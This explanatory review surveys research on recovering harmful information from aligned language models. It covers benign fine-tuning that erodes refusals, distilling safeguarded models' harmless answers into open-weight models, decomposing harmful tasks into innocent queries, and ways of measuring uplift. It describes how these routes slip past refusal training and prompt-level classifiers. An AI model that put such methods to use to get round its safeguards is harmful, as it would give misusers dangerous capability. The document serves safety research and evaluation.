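# Recovering harmful information from aligned language models through harmless-looking fine-tuning and queries

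## What does it mean to get harmful information through harmless interactions?

A large language model is a program that generates text after learning from vast amounts of it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer these models to the public as assistants, and train them to be helpful but to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon. A model trained this way is called *aligned*, and a response that declines to help is called a *refusal*.

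Refusal training teaches a model to turn down open requests for harmful information, but it does less to stop people from getting that information through steps that each look harmless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, notes that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. People can also get harmful information by fine-tuning the model, including on data that nobody would object to.

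Suppose a bakery keeps the recipe for its best-known loaf secret. The assistant at the counter knows the recipe and has instructions not to share it. The recipe can still get out without anyone persuading the assistant to break the rule. A new manager might train the assistant to be quick and obliging, without ever mentioning the recipe, until the assistant loses the habit of saying no. A home baker might take the bakery's public classes on other breads and learn enough to work out the recipe alone. Or a customer might ask about the flour one day and the oven the next, then combine the answers at home. Each step would look harmless on its own. Language models have a counterpart to each of these cases.

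### Where the information comes from

In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, developers train it on billions or trillions of examples. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the training material well. To do this, the model has to learn much of what the material is about, so facts from chemistry textbooks end up in the same weights as facts from cookery books.

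The model learns to refuse later, in post-training, when developers show it examples of good answers and reward the outputs that human raters prefer. Some of those examples and rewards teach it to decline harmful requests. Nothing in this procedure requires the model to lose the information it learned earlier. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) sorts safety measures by what they modify: outputs for refusal training, weights for unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), and training data for curation. Refusal training also changes the weights, but its target is the model's outputs.

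Researchers disagree about how far post-training just changes access to what a model learned in pre-training. The *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Zhou and colleagues put forward in 2023, holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, while later training teaches it which style of response to use. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps rising with a lot of further training, which would be odd if the model had already learned everything it needed. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) tried to make the dispute measurable by asking how short a program can be and still bring a given model up to a given score on a task. For some tasks 151 kilobytes was enough, about the size of one image file. But getting the best performance from a model that had only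 been pre-trained often took megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that figure by orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore has a substantial effect, even if much of that effect is to make stored abilities easy to reach.

Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result bears on refusals only by analogy. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, after post-training, some models had less information available at the point where they answer, although their representation of the text itself held up. It is therefore safer to claim that knowledge remains in a model than that the model can still use it. More direct evidence on refusals comes from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of 138 fine-tuned models. It reports that a request's harmfulness stays readable inside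 a model even as the model's refusals weaken.

### What each safeguard has to go on

Refusal training usually teaches a model to decide whether to comply by judging the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this as a binary decision, in which the model complies fully with a safe prompt and declines an unsafe one. If a request could serve a good or a bad purpose, the model may comply whenever it cannot classify the intent as clearly malicious. The paper proposes training on the safety of the answer instead, so that the model helps as much as the safety policy allows.

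Most commercial providers supplement the model with filters, which are separate classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Each filter sees only the text it checks, either the user's request or the model's answer. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a first generation of such filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The filters also required 23.7% more computing and slightly increased refusals of innocent questions.

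The next version replaced the two filters with one "exchange" classifier, which evaluates an answer together with the request that produced it, because a harmful answer may seem harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per jailbreaking attempt with this arrangement than with separate filters. To reduce computation, Anthropic put a probe in front of the classifier. The probe is a lightweight detector that uses the model's internal activity to identify suspicious exchanges and pass them on to the classifier. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts to break the resulting system. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of real traffic.

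Those are strong numbers, but they measure resistance to attempts to extract a forbidden answer, not what a person can do with the answers the system permits. Pairing the answer with its question helped because the two were related. Monday's exchange may also be related to Thursday's, or to the training of a different model on somebody else's computer, and a classifier that reads only one exchange cannot detect that. Safeguards that judge one request, or one request and its answer, are *prompt-level defences*, while a *stateful monitor* judges a user's requests together over time.

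### Fine-tuning, and who does it

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might use it to get drafts in its house style. Each example pairs an input with the desired answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable, one piece of text at a time. The standard objective measures only how probable the model makes the desired answers in the new examples. If those examples contain no refusals, nothing in the objective preserves the model's earlier tendency to refuse.

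Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing resources, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer. A model's weights are stored in matrices, which are large grids of numbers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original matrix W₀ and add a correction, so that the model computes with W₀ + BA. Only B and A are trainable. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, with r very small. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, W₀ holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 98,000 when r is 4.

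B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and shrank the file they had to save from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. LoRA matched or beat the quality of full fine-tuning on the models where they compared the two. It also shows how little has to change for a model to behave differently, since the original weights are kept and subtracting BA restores the original model.

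Two groups of people fine-tune models, and the first is customers of hosted services. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the customer uploads examples, the vendor runs the training and keeps the weights, and the customer gets access to the resulting model. The vendor can therefore inspect the data and filter the model's traffic.

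OpenAI is phasing out the fine-tuning service that Qi and colleagues tested. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option on 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Other services still offer fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a hosted service that dropped its waiting list in December 2025, lets customers fine-tune open-weight models with up to a trillion parameters.

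The second group is anyone with an *open-weight* model, whose parameters the developer has published for download. These users can train the model on their own machines, where no vendor checks the data, and can leave out any filter. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so this group has access to capable models.

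### Willingness and capability

Harmless-looking steps can recover two things, willingness and capability. Recovering willingness means that the model starts giving out information it held all along, like the bakery assistant who forgot to say no. Capability is recovered when somebody, or the model on their own computer, can do something they could not do before, like the home baker back from the classes.

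A model that no longer refuses harmful requests can reveal only what it has learned, and it may well invent answers about anything else. A common measure in this field is *harmful compliance*, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, which many papers call attack success rate. It measures willingness to answer, so it can rise a lot even if none of the answers are any good.

In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) separated capability from willingness by starting with open-weight models that other people had already altered never to refuse. Because these models already never refused, any improvement on harmful tasks after training on a protected model's innocent answers had to be an improvement in capability. The researchers estimated that this improvement closed roughly 40% of the gap between the open-weight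 model and an unrestricted leading model.

Which remedies make sense also depends on this distinction. Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training limits what a model can reveal once it stops refusing, but only until someone teaches it the missing material or enough related skills.

### Three routes, and how they differ from a jailbreak

| Route | Who acts | What reaches the safeguard | What the route recovers |
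|---|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | A developer adapting a model, or someone who wants its refusals gone | Ordinary training examples, and on a hosted service the later harmful request; nothing if the model is open-weight and runs privately | Willingness to answer |
| Training on another model's harmless answers | Someone with access to a safeguarded model and a copy of an open-weight one | Harmless questions and their answers, but none of the later training | Capability the open-weight model lacked |
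| Combining harmless answers | Someone questioning a safeguarded model, perhaps with a weaker model's help | Harmless questions and their answers, one at a time | Knowledge the questioner lacked |

Benign fine-tuning fits the description "harmless interactions" least well, because the user still has to ask for the harmful information after training the model on harmless data. On a hosted service, a filter can catch that request even if the model no longer refuses it. The route is most serious for open-weight models, where refusal training may be the only safeguard.

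Training an open-weight model on another model's answers to gain harmful capabilities is a variant of *distillation*, the common practice of training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Kaunismaa and colleagues added evidence that the student can improve at harmful tasks even when the teacher's answers contain nothing harmful. Once training is over, the attacker needs only the open-weight model, so it is too late for the teacher's provider to stop the attack by closing the account.

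Splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, then combining the answers, is called *decomposition*. The *International AI Safety Report* lists it among jailbreaks, which is reasonable in a catalogue of ways around safeguards. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) separates the two, and its distinction is more useful for a defender. A jailbreak either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the model produces a forbidden output. An "inferential adversary", as the paper calls it, succeeds by degrees, according to how much the permitted outputs help answer a forbidden question. A good enough filter can detect a jailbreak because the forbidden answer appears in the protected model's own output, but even a model that resisted every jailbreak would still give all the permitted answers.

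### Accident and misuse

Of the three routes, benign fine-tuning is the most likely to cause trouble by accident. Qi and colleagues, who showed early on that harmless data can weaken refusals, imagine a developer who turns an aligned model into a tutor for secondary-school pupils. The developer trusts the original safety training and checks only whether the tutoring is good. If fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, a pupil may be the first to notice. Qi and colleagues treat this case, which involves no attacker, separately from the case of someone who designs training data to remove the safeguards.

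The other two routes look more deliberate, but people can also take their individual steps for innocent reasons. A company might distil a stronger model's science answers to build a study aid and unintentionally make its model somewhat better at dangerous tasks too. A student revising for an exam may ask the same questions as someone assembling a harmful answer. Much of this information is *dual-use*, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, and the request often contains no sign of the user's purpose.

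Intent still makes a large practical difference. A developer whose fine-tuning accidentally removes a model's refusals will want to restore them, and will use a safer training method or run an extra test if one is available. Someone who wants the refusals gone will do neither, and nobody can require them to if the model is open-weight.

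## How can one tell whether a recovered answer would help someone do harm?

Most studies of weakened safeguards measure harmful compliance, which is how often a model gives harmful answers to harmful requests. Researchers give the model a fixed set of these requests, and a judge decides which answers are harmful. HarmBench, a widely used test set, has 200 one-sentence requests in its standard version. The judge is usually another language model, because people read slowly and may not know the subject. A cruder method is to search each answer for stock refusal phrases and count any answer without one as compliance.

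Either way, the figure mostly measures how willing the model is to answer. The answer itself may be vague, irrelevant, or a set of confidently worded instructions that would not work.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, give two reasons why judges struggle to do better. First, telling whether a weapon design would work takes expertise, which a model acting as judge may lack too. Second, researchers usually don't know how well the same model would have answered without any safeguards, so they have no baseline for measuring how much an attack reduced the quality of the answer.

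### What people find useful in a harmful answer

One response is to grade answers for usefulness instead of counting them. Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Easy*, began by asking people what makes an answer harmful. They considered four attributes:

- *actionability*: clear steps that a person could follow
- *informativeness*: relevant and meaningful detail
- *coherence*: a logical, consistent argument
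- *conciseness*: no wasted length

The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each of 10 harmful answers in 16 versions, one for every combination of informativeness, actionability, coherence and conciseness being present or absent. Twenty annotators rated the resulting 160 pairs of request and answer for harm, and a regression estimated how much each attribute contributed to the ratings. Informativeness had a weight of 0.45 and actionability 0.11, while coherence (0.01) and conciseness (0.00) hardly mattered.

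Chan and colleagues built a measure called HarmScore from the two attributes that counted. For a request Q and an answer R,

HarmScore(Q, R) = 0 if R is a refusal, and otherwise √(A × I),

where A is the answer's actionability and I its informativeness, each between 0 and 1. (The formula in the paper has the refusal condition back to front, but the explanation beside it makes the meaning clear.) Two small models, which the researchers fine-tuned for the purpose, supply the scores.

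The square root of the product is the *geometric mean*. An answer with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 gets √0.36, or 0.6, slightly less than the ordinary average of 0.65. The difference grows as the scores move apart. An answer full of relevant background but with no steps might score 1 and 0, which gives a HarmScore of 0, while the average would be 0.5. This fits the idea that a harmful answer needs both qualities. But the formula gives them equal weight, even though informativeness counted for about four times as much in the regression.

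To check HarmScore, 27 graduate students labelled 360 answers as harmful or not. HarmScore's correlation with their labels was 0.726, compared with 0.723 for a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o and 0.638 for HarmBench's classifier. So HarmScore was no real improvement on GPT-4o over the whole set. It did better on requests for practical instructions, such as chemical requests (0.881 against 0.864), but worse on misinformation (0.424 against 0.501), where the text itself is harmful and there are no steps to follow.

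HarmScore also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Chan and colleagues chose to score the relevance of the information instead, and neither group of raters tested any of the instructions. The measure therefore captures how useful an answer looks to someone without specialist knowledge. That is useful to know because such a person may well act on the answer, but incorrect instructions will not help them much.

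### Catching answers that look right and are wrong

In chemistry, one wrong detail can ruin a whole procedure. Kaunismaa and colleagues compared two automated ways of grading answers to eight chemical-weapons tasks.

The first was a keyword rubric used in earlier work. Researchers generate many good answers to a task with a strong model that does not refuse, pick out the recurring technical terms, and count how many appear in the answer being tested. The rubric does not measure whether the steps are in a feasible order. It also gives minor errors the same weight as errors that would make the attempt fail.

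The second was *anchored comparison*, in which a language model reads several reference answers, or anchors, and identifies three or four subgoals that they all share. A strong model then compares the tested answer with each anchor on every subgoal, judging technical accuracy, detail and coherence. The differences are averaged into a score from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors need not be correct, since they serve only as a fixed point of comparison.

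Kaunismaa and colleagues tested both graders in three ways. Chemical-weapons experts judged which answer in each of 120 pairs was more likely to work. A model inserted realistic mistakes into good answers to see whether the scores fell. Both graders also scored procedures for harmless compounds from a chemistry journal that publishes only methods that experts have checked.

| Test | Keyword rubric | Anchored comparison |
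|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts on the better of two answers | 75% | 88% |
| Planted mistakes that lowered the score | 10.5% | 50.9% |
| Score of the journal's procedures | About 40% of keywords | 4.6 out of 8 |
| Score of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks | 82% of keywords | 2.6 out of 8 |
| Score of Llama 3.3 70B on the same tasks | About 40% of keywords | 0.8 out of 8 |

The rubric agreed with the experts 75% of the time, but simply choosing the longer answer agreed with them 72% of the time. A more serious problem is that the rubric scored the journal's procedures, which chemists had checked, level with the output of Llama, a much weaker model than Claude, and far below Claude's own answers. The rubric's keywords came from strong models' answers, so it probably rewards sounding like a strong model.

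Anchored comparison got the order right, and experts found most of its written reasoning useful and accurate, but it missed about half the planted mistakes. The grading model sometimes reports faults or merits that aren't there, and the researchers tried to reduce these errors by averaging over repeated runs. It also tends to rate longer answers as more detailed, so they controlled for length. They found that harmless answers closed roughly 40% of the gap to an unrestricted leading model. That figure measures the quality of written procedures as graded by a model, so it doesn't show how close someone would be to a working weapon.

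### How much quality a broken refusal costs

Nikolić and colleagues avoided judges by using questions with known answers. They made models treat harmless subjects as forbidden. In some tests they instructed or fine-tuned a model to refuse mathematics or biology, and in others they reworded arithmetic problems so that the objects to count were bombs. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked the models' answers against the correct ones.

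This separates two quantities that harmful compliance runs together: how often the model answers, and how often its answers are right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without restrictions − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without restrictions,

counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answered. A model that gets 90% right when unrestricted and 45% right when jailbroken pays a tax of 50%. Some attacks cost almost nothing. Others got past the refusals just as reliably and cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, which leaves the model nearly useless. A table of success rates would have put both kinds at the top.

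Forcing an answer out of a model can make the answer worse, but this loss is shrinking as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks against several of Anthropic's Claude models on five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7% on average and only 2% under the strongest attack. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on this loss when arguing that a model is safe.

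The loss was larger on questions that needed reasoning. Across all the models, the drop was 21.8% on the set that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set that mainly tested recall. A preliminary experiment on a longer task that required the model to act over many steps found an average loss of 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6. All five main sets were multiple choice, so it is less certain how well a jailbroken model writes a long procedure from start to finish.

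Model-graded compliance figures for older or smaller models probably overstate the danger, because many of the answers would have been wrong. For recent models the overstatement is small, at least on questions of fact. Someone who asks only harmless questions doesn't need to break the model's refusals, so there is no reason to expect the individual answers to lose accuracy that way.

### Help compared with what?

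A correct answer does not make anyone more dangerous if the same information is on the first page of a web search. *Uplift* is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with what they already had.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, turn this into a subtraction. They assume an attacker who has a weak model that never refuses and access to a strong model with safeguards. For a set of harmful tasks T,

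Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes correctly by getting help from the strong model, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If the weak model manages 25% alone and the attacker reaches 65% with the strong model's help, the uplift is 40 percentage points.

Easy questions can't be used to measure much uplift, however much the strong model contributes. If the weak model already scores 85%, the measured uplift can be at most 15 points. Brown and colleagues found this problem in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Most of the models they tried, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80% on its chemical, biological and cybercrime requests after a simple jailbreak.

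Questions that the strong model readily answers cannot test its defences, because no safeguard blocks the answer. A high score on them shows only that the model knows the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one leading misuse benchmark without refusing. Those questions are close to dangerous subjects, but most do not break providers' rules.

A usable question is one that the weak model can't answer, the safeguarded model refuses, and a strong model without safeguards can answer. Such questions are rare. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidates and ended up with 50 in biology, plus some in cybersecurity. They had no answer key, so they counted an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it. Three models can share a mistake, so even this more careful test relies on models to determine the correct answers.

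Measured uplift depends as much on the weak model as on the strong one. As open-weight models improve, r_weak rises and measured uplift falls, even though nobody is safer, so an uplift figure should include its baseline and date.

### Trials with people

None of these measures account for the person using the model. A novice may ask the wrong question, miss an error in the answer, or understand the instructions but make a mistake in the lab. Controlled trials address this by comparing people given a model with people given only the internet.

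Language models helped novices a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with programming experience did the computing tasks. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. Four of the sets also had scores from experts using only the internet, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

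The models working alone often did better than the novices they helped. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models scored 0.492 and the novices using them scored 0.253. So a test of the model by itself can overstate what an ordinary user gets out of it. Novices with models were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were completely certain, they were right a little under half the time.

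Zhang and colleagues stress that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards barely hinder misuse. That conclusion may be too strong, because the material was dual-use and Brown and colleagues' 99.9% figure suggests that models may often not have refused questions of this kind.

Results were different in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked with harmless materials on five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so such filters cannot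 explain the outcome.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The group with models did succeed more often on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that having models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

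The trial could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, takes the null result as some assurance that there was no large effect, which seems about right.

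*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two trials, suggests that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. A common explanation is that physical work depends on *tacit knowledge*, which people gain only by doing. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, likewise starts from the view that people untrained in biology often lack skill more than knowledge.

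A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, complicates that explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had credited 56 people in the model group with the right choice, but only 12 finished the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

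But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis found that only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate under the original count. The models had often given bad advice at a stage that needed no manual skill, though nobody can know whether the people they misled would have failed later anyway. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find more uplift, because they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

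This matters for model-graded results because the advice that misled the participants was fluent and specific. A compliance judge would count it as a success, and a keyword rubric might well score it highly, though better graders would have caught some of it. The reanalysis also makes the 2025 trial less reassuring, because the models' own errors were part of what protected against misuse then, and those errors are becoming rarer.

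A trial with people can still depend on how their answers are graded. The AI company Reflection had novices write a plan for a biological weapon using either its Beam model or Kimi K3, another company's model. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for a developer who wants to know what a release would add. But the plans were still scored with a rubric, though a better-informed one, for which experts chose and weighted 14 features that a workable plan should contain. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also acknowledges that the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and had no laboratory stage.

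Laboratory trials are rare more because of the time they take than because of their cost. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology questions. It also took four people more than a year of work. Hong and colleagues published their results on models from mid-2025 in February 2026, and unless such trials get much faster, developers will keep replacing models before the results are published.

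## Does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken a model's refusals?

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals. The size of the effect varies widely with the data, the model and the training settings, and researchers disagree about how much of it a careful developer could avoid.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues demonstrated the effect on two then-current models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service. Llama-2-7b-Chat is an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They trained both on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with good answers. One instruction asks for the three primary colours. They also trained the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, which developers use to build models that can discuss images.

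Each model then received 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as harmful compliance. Fine-tuning for a single pass through Alpaca raised the rate of harmful compliance from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama. Dolly raised it less, from 4.5% to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6% to 12.1% in Llama. LLaVA-Instruct raised Llama's rate from 0% to 18.8%.

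Openly harmful data had a much larger effect. When Qi and colleagues trained the same models on 100 harmful examples, the rates reached 91.8% and 80.0%. Ordinary data removed only some of the models' refusals, but a developer could cause that loss without doing anything unusual. More passes through Alpaca did not necessarily raise the rates further, perhaps because too much training on one dataset also makes a model's answers to harmful requests less competent.

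### Some harmless examples do much more damage than others

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, asked whether all the examples in a harmless dataset contribute equally to this loss. They worked mainly with the same Llama model, which at first complied with none of their 520 harmful requests. Training it on 100 random examples from Alpaca raised compliance to 13.0%, averaged over five runs. Compliance rose to 71.0% when they instead chose 100 Alpaca examples that they judged likely to weaken its refusals, compared with 34.6% for the whole dataset and 65.8% for 100 openly harmful examples.

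The pattern was similar for Dolly, where random examples led to 8.2% and the chosen ones to 53.3%. Both sets were the same size and went through the same training, so the difference must come from the examples themselves. He and colleagues had already removed openly harmful entries, so a provider that screens customers' training data for such content would have found little.

Which examples are used matters for accidents as well as attacks. The five runs on random Alpaca examples averaged 13.0% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so two developers who took different small samples from the same dataset could end up with noticeably different models.

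### A test of 138 fine-tuned models

Most of those results come from Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. In November 2026, Cao, Lyu and colleagues published a much larger test on newer models, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. The paper is mainly about what happens inside a model when refusals weaken, but it also gives the most systematic picture so far of when they weaken. All the models tested are open-weight, with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

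The researchers fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca (a programming counterpart of Alpaca) are *instruction-style*, meaning they contain many kinds of request. GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions) are *task-style*, meaning each contains only one kind of question.

The researchers did each LoRA run on 1,600 examples and repeated it with three random seeds, which control the randomness in training, for a total of 120 models. They made another 18 by fully fine-tuning two of the original models, which changes every weight, on the three instruction-style datasets. They then gave each fine-tuned model 288 harmful requests from public test sets, and a language model judged whether it had complied. A second judge from a different model family agreed on 98.7% of the answers from the main LoRA runs.

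Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models. These included 81 of the 90 models trained on instruction-style data, but only 3 of the 48 trained on task-style data. In the other nine instruction-style models, it still rose by 2 to 10 points. In the LoRA runs on the seven models of conventional design, the median rise was 22 points each for Alpaca and Dolly, and 15 for Code-Alpaca.

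| Model | Before | Instruction-style data, LoRA | Task-style data, LoRA | Instruction-style data, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% | 53.5–84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% | 40.6–70.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% | Not tested |

The first row is the clearest case. Llama-3.1-8B refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank before fine-tuning. It answered with a numbered plan after one run on Alpaca, but still refused after a run of the same length on GSM8K.

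Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did in the two models trained with both methods. All 18 fully fine-tuned models crossed the 10-point threshold and complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. These rates are a little less certain than the others because the answers were less fluent and the two judges agreed on only 93.3% of them.

The random seed also had a large effect. With the same model and dataset, compliance rates across the three LoRA seeds typically differed by 5 percentage points, but the difference could reach 26. Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca complied with 10.1%, 13.2% or 35.8% of harmful requests, depending only on the seed. A developer who tests one fine-tuned model and then releases another from a repeat of the same training may therefore release a model much less safe than the one tested.

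A few hundred examples were enough to weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues checked some of the LoRA runs partway through training. Among those that ended with weakened refusals, the median rise was 9 points after 200 examples, 18 after 400 and 22 at the end, so stopping at 400 would have prevented little of the weakening.

The rates don't measure how often the models gave dangerous help. Answers were at most 128 tokens long, or roughly a hundred words, and the judge counted partial help as compliance. The requests also vary in seriousness. One answer that counted as compliance listed tools for collecting email addresses from websites.

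### Is task-style data safe?

Fine-tuning on narrow datasets can occasionally weaken refusals. The three task-style models that crossed the 10-point threshold were all versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on GSM8K. Their harmful compliance rose from 1.0% to between 24.3% and 35.8%, so training this model on mathematics problems weakened its refusals about as much as training on Alpaca did for other models.

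Other researchers have found more damage from training on mathematics. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K made two models, including Llama-3.1-8B, substantially less safe. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 0.3% of harmful requests after training on GSM8K, with every random seed. Differences in the training settings or the test questions may explain the conflict. He and colleagues also found that randomly chosen mathematics data harmed Llama 2's safety more than randomly chosen general instructions did, whereas Cao and colleagues usually found the reverse.

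The type of dataset is therefore a useful first guess about risk, but no substitute for testing the fine-tuned model.

### How much is due to poor training settings?

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that much of the reported damage comes from careless training and is not inherent to fine-tuning. The main settings at issue are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and the batch size, the number of examples used in each update. High learning rates and small batches can make training unstable and move the weights far from their starting values.

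Refusals may weaken first because they are more sensitive to changes in the model's weights. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a Llama 2 model, its refusals disappeared while its general usefulness declined only slowly.

Choosing better settings helped a lot:

| Model and dataset | Harmful compliance, standard settings | Harmful compliance, best settings found |
|---|---|---|
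| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% |

Better settings cut harmful compliance by 56% to 79%, so the argument explains a large part of the damage. But the tuned Qwen and Phi models still complied with more than one in eight harmful requests, while Llama 2 complied with almost none before fine-tuning.

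The tuned Llama model scored about as well as before on general usefulness, but its score on complicated harmless requests fell from 80.5 to 74.8. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model being less helpful overall. Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that finding good settings takes resource-intensive trial and error.

Earlier work by Qi and colleagues similarly found that higher learning rates and smaller batches did more damage. But their 16.1% for Llama 2 on Alpaca came from the officially recommended settings, with a batch size of 128, so following the recommendations did not prevent the damage. Customers of the hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have changed the learning rate or batch size anyway, because they controlled only the number of passes through the data.

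Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used fairly gentle training settings, with LoRA, a batch size of 64 and the same low learning rate as Qi and colleagues. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model on Alpaca and on Dolly, with five seeds for each combination. Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models may have rarely refused harmful requests to begin with. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without that training.

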